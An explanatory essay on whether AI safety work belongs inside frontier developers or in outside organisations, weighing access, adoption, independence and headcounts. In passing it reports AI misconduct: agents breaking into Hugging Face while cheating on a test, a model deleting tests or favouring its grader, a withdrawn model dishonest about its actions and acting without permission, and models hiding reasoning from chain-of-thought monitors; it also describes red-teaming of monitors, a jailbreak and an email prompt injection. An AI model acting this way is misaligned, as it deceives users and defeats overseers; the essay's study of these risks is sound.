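# Integrating safety work into the research practice of AGI developers

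## What it means to integrate safety work into AI development

AGI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI systems and aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Many people, including many of the developers' own staff, think such systems could cause serious harm, but they disagree about where the work of preventing it should take place. One approach is integration, in which the developer's own staff do safety work within its ordinary research from the start of a project. The other is to rely on outside organisations, meaning nonprofits, universities, government institutes and firms that do safety work but do not build frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

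Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as training a model to write longer computer programs without help. Safety work is research and practice meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, such as testing whether that same model would help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Alignment is the part of safety work that aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a model to make a faulty program pass its tests, an aligned model repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in a group look for danger, report it and are taken seriously. Where it is strong, a junior engineer who notices something odd in the logs of a training run reports it the same day, and her manager pauses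 the run to investigate.

The debate over integration is older than most of the developers. People worried about advanced AI were already having it in 2011, when one attempt to estimate the value of persuading AI researchers was published, but they had almost no standing with those researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics until quite recently dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Much of the research has since moved into the companies and into nonprofits that have more money than universities and can move faster. The developers now employ many safety researchers, so integration is partly about how colleagues work together and no longer only about how outsiders can persuade AI researchers.

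### The stages of making a frontier model

Outsiders' access tends to widen as a model nears release, which is also when changing it has become expensive.

Work on a model starts with collecting an enormous amount of text and code. Pretraining then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well what comes next in that data. Before pretraining, safety staff can remove material such as detailed instructions for making pathogens, so that the model is less likely to learn it. Normally only the developer's own staff can do this for a frontier model, because the data are confidential and training a comparable model costs too much for others. According to Transformer, a frontier model in 2025 takes more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. An outside group can test a filtering method on a small model, but it cannot be sure that the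 method will work on large models or that a developer will adopt it.

The developer then trains the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the model may learn to get high scores without doing the task. Safety staff can design graders that are harder to fool, and they can examine checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to see how it is changing. Apollo Research is an outside group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a finding from earlier joint work with OpenAI that models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning went on. A tester with only the released model could not have traced that change.

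OpenAI plans to let some outsiders examine its training runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's plan to let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sample checkpoints, records of training attempts and monitoring records from its largest reinforcement learning run. Researchers from Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

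Employees often use a new model before the public does, to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Safety work at this stage means limiting what the model can access and monitoring what it does, because it can cause harm before it goes on sale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The developers own the monitoring systems, but outsiders have briefly tested them. An employee of METR, a nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and published the results in March 2026. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same with OpenAI's monitoring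 and reported in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which suggests that the companies' own staff had missed some.

Developers run formal tests during development and test more intensively before release. They commonly tie this testing to a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both combine automated tests with red-teaming. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to get past a model's defences through role play, misleading instructions and repeated questions. Outside groups also take part regularly. OpenAI has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including deception, offensive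 hacking and planning laboratory biology work.

Tests can become too easy to track a model's progress, however. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of the company's cyber tests. It had also roughly reached the point where Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that it might automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Transformer's *Going in blind* reported that the company then surveyed 16 employees, who decided that the model probably could not. Sixteen employees' opinions are a weak basis for such a judgement, but an outside tester could hardly have run the survey, since it presumably drew on the employees' own experience of the model.

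At release, the developer's staff choose who gets which abilities, train the model to refuse certain requests and watch accounts for misuse. The company also decides whether to release the model. Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and the company had no obligation to follow AISI's advice. After release, anyone with an account can probe the model, including the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

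### Four arrangements

METR is a good example of an outside organisation. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. It now evaluates models before release and publishes reviews of the developers' own risk reports. Such a group can choose its questions without regard to anyone's product schedule, but it depends on the developer for anything that isn't public.

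A developer can instead set up a dedicated safety team, such as Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. Its members work closely with the models and the engineers who build them, although Transformer notes that access varies within companies and that some employees report having little more access than academics. Safety team members also answer to the same management as the people whose work they may want to delay. A company can also dissolve such a team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team.

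Spreading safety duties across all the research teams goes further. The people who write a grader would then also check whether a model can cheat it, instead of leaving that to another department weeks later. In *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column by Parmy Olson carried in Mint, Anthropic claims that safety runs through all its key teams and is "not siloed into one function". This is the fullest form of integration because safety work begins when the project does, not when a separate team first sees the model at the testing stage. However, it may leave no particular person or team responsible for saying no.

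Embedded assessors work inside a developer but are employed by an outside organisation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will supply them: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them. Anthropic has taken in six METR researchers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The two companies' terms differ considerably.

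In practice the arrangements overlap. Anthropic has a named safety team, says that its other teams share the work, and hosts assessors from METR, an outside organisation. So hardly anyone has to choose only one arrangement. People disagree instead about where an additional researcher or dollar would do the most good, and about which arrangement still works when safety conflicts with a product launch.

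### How many people, and how much money

When the developers declined to give Olson figures for their staff, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. According to Mint, the firm searched broadly and considered even people on temporary fellowships and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for finding flaws), but it probably still missed some relevant staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but again declined to supply their own numbers. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own staff materially understated how many people there work on reducing risks.

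An earlier count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives much smaller numbers for the developers. It lists 70 organisations that do or did technical safety work and estimates the full-time equivalents at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, though the author describes the final step as an intuitive guess. The estimated totals are about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical estimate includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, compared with 50 at AISI.

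The two counts for Anthropic differ by a factor of three. Hiring between the two may explain some of the gap, but the definitions probably explain more. Glass.ai counted anyone who helps make AI safe and trustworthy, including people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and acknowledged that this could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time. Readers found errors in both directions. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, pointed out in a comment on the analysis that the 25 people listed for the centre cover a very broad range of ethics and humanities topics. The film *The AI Doc* gives a third figure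 of fewer than 200 people focused on safety, compared with more than 20,000 working on AGI. Tom's Guide repeats these numbers without giving a method.

The share of technical safety researchers who work for developers depends on which count is used. In the 2025 figures, it was roughly one in seven. If Glass.ai's count of 373 replaces the entries for developers, the share rises to about two in five, but that calculation uses a broad definition for researchers inside the companies and a narrow one for those outside.

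Headcounts also measure dedicated safety teams much better than safety work shared across a company. If a company spreads safety work across its research, few of the people doing it will have "safety" in their job titles, so a LinkedIn search will miss them. The search will find just as few at a company that neglects safety. Anthropic's complaint about its count of 119 may therefore be fair, but outsiders cannot check it without the internal figures that the company declined to give.

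Money is harder to add up because the published sums cover different things. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer's account of 2025. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic has named as an embedded evaluator, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Spread evenly, that would be about $200 million a year from each company, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving had granted over the whole period. But this is expected spending, not actual spending, and a company has far more freedom than a grantmaker to count ordinary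 engineering costs as safety.

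## The case for doing safety work inside the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both published arguments for combining safety and capabilities work in early 2023. In February, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that discussing the two separately was "a false dichotomy" because they often have to advance together. It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise. In March, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* said that the need to do safety research on frontier models was a major reason the company exists.

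Those statements date from a time when most people knew this kind of AI as a chatbot. The agents of 2026 can work unattended for days. OpenAI still makes the argument, though with more alarm. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". He also wrote that no developer had solved either problem well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

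The case for integration is a bundle of separate arguments, and one of them can fail without bringing down the rest.

### Access to models and training runs

In 2023, Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need to work with large models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to know how a method's effects change as models grow, because the models they worry about most do not exist yet. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from studying them.

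Anthropic argued that it had to build its own systems because buying access to a model was not enough. A customer can send a model text and read its replies, but interpretability, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) need more than that.

The history of chain-of-thought monitoring supports the argument. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and a monitor can read that text for signs that the model plans to cheat. OpenAI's researchers got their first strong results with such models in mid-2023, and by Pachocki's account they saw the potential for monitoring during development. OpenAI did not release a reasoning model to the public until o1-preview in September 2024, so for about a year outsiders had no OpenAI reasoning model on which to try the idea.

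Staff who use an unreleased model can also notice problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed new kinds of failure. The company suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. People outside the company could not have found these failures because they did not have the model.

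Insiders also know facts about training that affect how worried anyone should be. In June 2026 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that, for now, reinforcement learning used tasks that lasted a week at most. He therefore expected models to learn to seek short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-term goals. An outsider could follow that reasoning but would have had to guess how long the tasks were.

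These arguments hold only if the important problems do not show up in smaller or public models, and Anthropic's 2023 plans suggest that some do. The company intended to study deception by training it into small models, because the same experiment on a very capable model could be dangerous. Its interpretability researchers had also made progress on small language models, and a university could do either kind of work.

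The argument also assumes that only employees can get enough access to a frontier model, and events in 2026 have weakened that assumption. According to ITPro, the outside assessors at OpenAI may see source code, training data and internal technical documents as well as checkpoints, and may talk to the engineers responsible. thezvi objects that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Even so, it shows that researchers need the company's permission more than they need to work for it. Experiments are needed to find out whether outsiders with that permission can do the work as fast and as well as staff.

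### Getting a method into a real model

A safety method does no good until somebody uses it on a system that matters. Anthropic therefore argued that research alone was not enough, and that it was also important to build an organisation that could quickly apply the latest safety research to real systems.

Before a developer can use a safety method invented at a university, somebody there has to read the paper, decide that it justifies changing the current training process, and rebuild the method to run on the company's own code and at a much larger scale. Any of these steps can fail, and they take time, which is scarce if AGI is only a few years away. An employee of the developer can build the method for the company's training process from the start, and usually has a manager whose job includes persuading the rest of the company to use it.

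OpenAI gives a small example from its work on long tasks. Its staff found that models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. The people who noticed this could get the next round of training changed to improve the model's memory, and the retrained model stayed aligned for longer.

A bigger success, cited by both Pachocki and Anthropic, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on scores that reflect people's preferences between its answers. RLHF was key to the early AI assistants and so made a lot of money. Anthropic acknowledged that people argue about whether it was really safety research, but answered that later safety methods had built on it and that developers may invest more in safety if safer models are also more valuable.

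But developers would probably have adopted a method that improved their products even if it had come from outside. The adoption of RLHF is therefore weak evidence about methods that make a model slower, more expensive or less capable, which a company has reason to ignore. Developers have also adopted methods from outside, such as AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.

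This argument assumes that developers leave outside safety methods unused because the inventors work elsewhere. If the methods go unused mainly because they are expensive, bringing the inventors into the company will not help much. Comparing how often developers adopt expensive methods from their own staff with how often they adopt equally expensive ones from outside would test the assumption.

### Designing precautions in

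Chain-of-thought monitoring also shows why it can help to involve safety staff from the start. If training scores only the outcome of a task, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its written reasoning. If a grader also penalises bad thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, and the monitor then can't detect them. OpenAI has tried not to supervise the reasoning. It also hid the reasoning from users of o1-preview. Pachocki says this was mainly to prevent later pressure to supervise it. A lesser motive was to stop others from training their own models on it.

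OpenAI could make that choice fairly easily while it was still designing the product. A company that had already trained a model to write only acceptable thoughts might have to retrain it to make the same choice.

Even this precaution is becoming less useful. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and training does have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to fix these problems, but for now OpenAI can rely on the method less and less.

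After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI significantly restructured its research systems, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It put models inside more restrictive virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real one) and cut entire computing clusters off from the internet. Building the systems that way from the start might have prevented the break-in and would presumably have cost less, but nobody can say how much less without figures for both approaches.

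OpenAI now wants safety checks to come earlier. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a frontier reinforcement learning run should not continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Early precautions may be less burdensome than late ones, but OpenAI said that its new requirements slowed releases.

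OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from about early 2025, describes a more ambitious version. The company hoped to learn how to improve safety and capability together by training on a single objective. It conceded that safety is harder to measure than, say, skill at mathematics, and therefore harder to optimise. This is a serious difficulty because training improves what can be scored, so a joint objective could easily favour capability.

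Designing a precaution in also requires knowing early enough that it will be necessary. In 2023, Anthropic expected methods for finding and fixing safety problems to be very hard to plan in advance and to need repeated trial. Similarly, OpenAI's staff discovered the failures of its long-running model by using it. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that people already recognise. For other dangers, it needs evidence that teams find problems sooner when safety staff are present from the start than when they are called in for testing.

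### Informing the people who decide

OpenAI insists that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", however much research developers automate (Fortune, 2026). Those people need to understand what could go wrong. They have to make these choices throughout a project, so an outside report that arrives just before release is too late to inform most of their decisions.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have internal bodies that can review safety decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review judgements about whether a model has adequate protections, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those judgements. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of the developers' policies, quotes a rule that bodies such as this council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.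 A safety researcher inside the company can use the logs to explain a strange result to such a body the same day, while an outside researcher may first have to negotiate access to them.

This favours integration only if ignorance is an important cause of bad decisions, and it may be a smaller cause than competition. Pachocki understands the dangers about as well as anyone and describes them bluntly. Yet he writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He does not think that greatly speeding up such research is the right choice for the field as a whole. A company can have a well-informed chief scientist and still press on because its rivals might. Pachocki does say that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary,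 so the useful evidence is what informed managers have done when holding back hurt their company.

### Influence and warnings

Employees can sometimes change a decision themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

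This is good evidence that insiders can matter, but weaker evidence that they can prevail when safety and profit conflict, because a model that misleads its users is also a bad product. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business and said that the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also still had a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, to sell.

Staff have considerable power when they act together. In 2023, Sam Altman remained chief executive of OpenAI after its board tried to remove him, mainly because employees supported him. But those employees were backing management, whereas a safety team that wants to delay a launch has to oppose management, probably with fewer colleagues on its side.

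If persuasion fails, insiders can warn the public. Anthropic said in 2023 that if alignment proved essentially unsolvable, its role would be to gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent catastrophe and to sound the alarm. In September 2026 one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, warned the public by leaving. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Coxon was quitting the industry because he feared developers were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody could control. Coxon thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Pachocki published his own warning the same week and stayed in his job.

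Warnings from developers are less credible because a claim that a model is dangerously powerful also advertises the model. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the developers "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. Researchers who resign can escape some of that suspicion, but they lose the access that made their knowledge valuable. Those who stay may face limits on what they can publish or say. The argument from influence therefore holds only if managers listen even when that means giving something up, and staff can object without losing their jobs.

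### Some of the work, or most of it

Some safety work almost certainly has to happen inside developers, because a developer is unlikely to let outsiders run its training or watch everything its employees do with a new model. The claim that most safety work should happen there is much stronger. It holds only if an additional researcher would do more good at a developer than elsewhere, after accounting for whoever the developer would have hired instead.

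Developers give each researcher far more computing power than most outside groups can, which makes large experiments possible and small ones faster. Their researchers also have expert colleagues nearby and access to the newest models, which may be the best research assistants. Altman and Pachocki (2026) say in *Built for broad benefit* that enough progress on alignment will require AI systems that test ideas and look for mistakes alongside OpenAI's researchers. Fortune reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August 2026. However, that figure isn't limited to safety experiments, and the same assistants also help capabilities researchers. The advantage favours safety only if safety researchers gain more from it or get a larger share of the computing power.

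The value of taking a job at a developer depends partly on who would take it otherwise. If someone who worries about AI declines, the job may go to someone who worries less. But developers' safety teams attract many more applicants than they can hire, so the next candidate may be nearly as good and just as concerned. In that case, the first candidate would add little by accepting and might do more by working on a subject that the developers neglect, such as highly theoretical work that needs no frontier model.

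The developers' statements support only the weaker claim. In 2023 Anthropic wanted a wide range of public and private bodies to support safety research, and OpenAI wanted new systems to be independently audited before release. OpenAI later wrote that no single organisation could make AGI safe. Pachocki now wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, and suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

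How much safety work should happen inside developers may also depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic considered three possibilities in 2023. If existing methods were largely sufficient, or if a great deal of engineering would solve the problem, the people training the models would do much of the necessary work. If the problem was close to impossible, the most valuable result would be proof strong enough to persuade governments and rival companies to stop. Researchers would need frontier models to produce that proof, but it would be more convincing if people with no stake in selling the models had checked it.

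## The case for keeping safety work outside the developers

Some critics think that a safety researcher who joins OpenAI or Anthropic makes the world more dangerous. Others don't object to researchers joining these companies but want many to stay outside, where they can speak freely about them. A third group worries about the banks, hospitals and software firms that use AI but employ hardly anyone who understands how it fails.

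Critics with different views can all say that safety work belongs outside the developers, so people often treat their arguments as the same. But only those who think safety work inside the developers does net harm oppose it altogether. Someone who wants independent critics, or safety staff in every hospital, can still be glad that Google DeepMind has a safety team.

### The net-harm argument

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives four reasons not to do such research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Safety researchers cannot invent general safety methods as fast as their colleagues make models more complex and connect them to more of the world. Their methods can help the company build products, and their findings about dangers can give colleagues ideas for new capabilities. Competition leads managers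 to move safety staff onto commercial work, though Remmelt's evidence for this was a third-hand report about Google DeepMind that he could not confirm. A visible safety effort also helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

If researchers cannot keep up, they achieve little and waste their time, but they do no harm. If a manager moves them to product work, the company gains product engineers it could probably have hired anyway. An argument for net harm therefore has to rest on how safety work benefits the company's products and reputation.

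*When is AI safety research harmful* explains the effect on products with the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Such a robot would not be profitable, so its maker would have to fix the fault before selling the robot. If researchers fix that fault but miss a much rarer one that could make every robot dangerous at once, the world may be in more danger even though each robot is safer, because millions of homes now have one of the robots.

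Joe Rogero, who works on communications at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies similar reasoning to language models in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025). His main example is RLHF, because it made chatbots much easier to sell. He does not expect managers to force safety researchers into capabilities work, but he thinks most of the safety work they already do helps the company keep scaling, or gives it an excuse to, without solving the hard parts of alignment.

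Rogero supports many forms of alignment work and expects many of them to advance capabilities very little or not at all. He objects to doing the work at a company that will exploit any commercial value it has. But developers would probably adopt profitable methods from outside too, so moving the research outside would keep it from speeding up capabilities only if outside researchers chose less commercially useful subjects or kept some results to themselves.

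The argument about reputation depends more on who employs the researcher. In the discussion under his post, Remmelt distinguished how safe a system is from how safe people believe it is. A developer needs customers, investors and governments to tolerate what it does. If its safety team increases their confidence in the system more than it improves the system's actual safety, they will let the company take risks they would otherwise have stopped.

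Remmelt also complained about 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation whose job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety jobs, including IT support engineer and "prompt engineer and librarian". Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at these companies, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. His colleague Conor Barnes said the organisation had dropped the prompt engineer post and restored accidentally removed links to its article on the risks and benefits of such jobs. Three months later, *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024) reported that 80,000 Hours had become more concerned about these jobs but still thought some were a good idea.

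A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked whether such recommendations lend the companies some of the adviser's reputation. They probably do, a little, but it is much less clear that this weakens support for restrictions. Nobody in these exchanges measured whether people who know about a developer's safety team want less regulation, and some insiders, such as Pachocki, have publicly asked for more.

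The closeness between safety researchers and AI developers looks odd when compared with the fossil fuel industry. Environmental campaigners do not normally take jobs at oil companies, and their friends would not congratulate them if they did. By contrast, people worried about AI have invested in AI companies and founded them. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind, and safety researchers left OpenAI to start Anthropic as a more careful alternative.

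The comparison is limited because an oil company cannot do research that makes burning oil harmless, whereas safety researchers hope to make AI safe to use. A campaign to shame AI companies would also do the most damage to those whose staff care about safety, and could let rivals that care less take the lead. That outcome might still be preferable if the less careful company reached AGI several years later and researchers learned a great deal in the meantime.

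### Would the developers build it anyway?

One commenter on LessWrong answered Remmelt that the companies may well develop superintelligence "with or without" safety people. The commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns down a job, someone less skilled and less concerned will take it. The company will still advertise its commitment to safety, but will have one fewer person telling colleagues that the technology could kill them. The commenter also recommended capabilities jobs, because colleagues will find an engineer's fears harder to dismiss than a safety specialist's.

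Replying to another person who doubted that leaving these jobs to others helps, Remmelt said that treating the choice as purely individual can be limiting. He wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to jointly stop recommending the jobs, so that the public could see that people who work on AI safety did not endorse the companies. A boycott would send a clearer message than one refusal. But developers need reliable products, so they would keep hiring people to make chatbots behave. They would mostly lose staff who study dangers that do not yet cost them money, the people Remmelt should least want to remove.

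The commenter's reply also has a weakness. So many people apply for developers' safety jobs that a researcher's replacement may be nearly as good, in which case taking the job does little harm but also little good. The problem is worse for capabilities jobs. As Rogero observes, anyone who takes one believing that a replacement would have done it equally well has to hope not to do it better.

A commenter on Rogero's essay gave an example in which the developers have a 20 per cent chance of solving alignment and nonprofits have an 80 per cent chance. If the chances are independent and one success is enough, the combined chance is 1 − (0.8 × 0.2), or 84 per cent. A researcher who raises the developers' chance by 0.01 percentage points raises the combined chance by only 0.002 points, because the nonprofits would usually have succeeded anyway. The researcher may also speed up capabilities and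 leave the nonprofits less time. If that lowers the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points, it cancels the gain.

These figures are invented, but they show how much the net-harm argument depends on confidence in outsiders. If nonprofits have only a 20 per cent chance, the researcher would have to lower it by 0.01 points, four times as much, to cancel the same gain. The calculation also assumes that a nonprofit's solution is enough by itself, but a developer has to use it. Rogero thinks a developer's capabilities staff could probably follow a good enough manual written by outsiders. That may be true of a finished manual, but safety methods have so far needed a lot of adaptation to work on a frontier model.

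Remmelt said whistleblowing could change his mind. In February 2024 he knew of no researcher who had exposed malpractice at an AGI developer, and his critic on LessWrong replied that the models were not yet dangerous enough. Rogero expects little from whistleblowers even when models are more dangerous, because companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior people, an employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. Jacob Coxon publicly warned about where the industry is heading when he left Anthropic in 2026. This is a partial counterexample to Remmelt's point, though such a warning gives a regulator less to act on than documents would.

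Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gives the most careful reply to the net-harm argument. Carlsmith was leaving the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. He thinks technology like Anthropic's has a double-digit percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He still guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that this does not settle whether he should work there, because he knows safety researchers who seem to do good at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful.

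That last point is enough to refute the claim that safety research at a developer generally does net harm. A company can be dangerous without each person in it adding to the danger, and most of a developer's products and reputation would survive any one researcher's absence. The argument still counts against particular jobs, especially those that mainly make a product easier to sell or a company easier to trust. It would also be much stronger if one were confident, as Remmelt is, that nobody can make such general systems safe.

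### Independence

Carlsmith is unusually open about what he gave up by working at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He may write freely on other AI subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, but he keeps the communications staff informed. He also expects informal pressure, and says he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do the public writing he wants.

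Carlsmith also has a financial stake. Much of an Anthropic employee's pay comes as equity, so a decision to delay a model or drop out of the AI race could cost the staff who argued for it a lot of money. One reader asked why someone whose job includes evaluating Claude's character would accept shares. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it. He decided to accept it for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family.

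Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said that equity had almost no effect on their own decisions. They thought their social circle, a secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were more likely to bias them. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. If the employee is right, though, paying safety staff entirely in cash would leave most of the bias, and the surest way to avoid it is to work outside the company.

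An academic who finds that a developer's preferred safety method fails can publish the result without the developer's permission. Her salary doesn't depend on the method, and her closest colleagues haven't spent a year building it. This independence matters most when a finding would delay a profitable release, because insiders then have the most reason to doubt the finding or understate it.

Outsiders also have interests that can bias their judgment. A nonprofit that raises money by warning about AI has a financial reason to discount good news, and a young researcher may hope to work for the company she is criticising. Groups that examine unreleased models need the developer to give them access, and sometimes to pay them. A commenter on Carlsmith's post pointed out that people who are pessimistic about AI also have friends who agree with them. But outsiders are likely to make different mistakes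 from developers, so it is useful to hear from both.

Independence also has a disadvantage. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote just before joining a developer's safety team, gives being close to the action as its first reason in favour. Staff see how frontier models are really designed and released, and can better predict what will happen next. Outsiders may be free to say anything but lack the information to know what needs to be said. AISI, for instance, could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

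Insiders may be more persuasive within the company. An employee who owns shares and argues for an expensive delay can tell colleagues that it will cost her as much as them. But her shares also add to the public's suspicion that her warnings are really advertising.

Outside researchers cannot replace safety staff at the developers, but this does not show that internal staff are enough. The case for independence is that enough capable people should work outside the developers to check their claims, and this is compatible with having safety staff inside. Similarly, a large company employs its own accountants and has an outside firm audit the accounts, which does not imply that the accountants do harm.

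The developers' hiring of safety researchers would become an objection to integration if they took so many of the best people that too few remained to check them. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's concentration of safety researchers could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company, and he admits that he is adding to that concentration. The available headcounts suggest that most technical safety researchers still work outside the developers, but we can't tell from them whether the most experienced ones do.

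### Safety staff wherever people use AI

A developer finishes a model before knowing most of what customers will do with it. A bank may use the model to score loan applications, and a hospital may use it to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The model may pass all of the developer's tests and still put one group of patients at a disadvantage, because of the hospital's own records or because nurses stop questioning its advice.

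Security depends on the customer as well. Suppose a bank gives an agent access to its email and lets it change clients' details. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions to the agent. The bank can limit the damage by giving the agent read-only access to the details, but only if somebody there understands the danger. The developer may never learn what permissions the bank granted, and if the bank runs an open model on its own computers, the developer can't see what the agent is doing.

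Other industries with dangerous products already expect their customers to employ safety staff. In cloud computing, the provider protects the data centres and basic services, while the customer must protect its own data and decide who can log in. International aviation rules require airlines and maintenance firms to manage safety, even though Boeing or Airbus designed the aircraft. Hospitals report side effects after a drug goes on sale, because no trial can include every kind of patient or combination of medicines.

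Banking may be the closest comparison. In 2011, after the financial crisis, American regulators told banks to manage the risk that a quantitative model is wrong or that staff misuse it, even when another company built the model. The people who own a model are responsible for it, a separate group tests it, and internal auditors check both. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who have no stake in the model but enough standing to get it changed.

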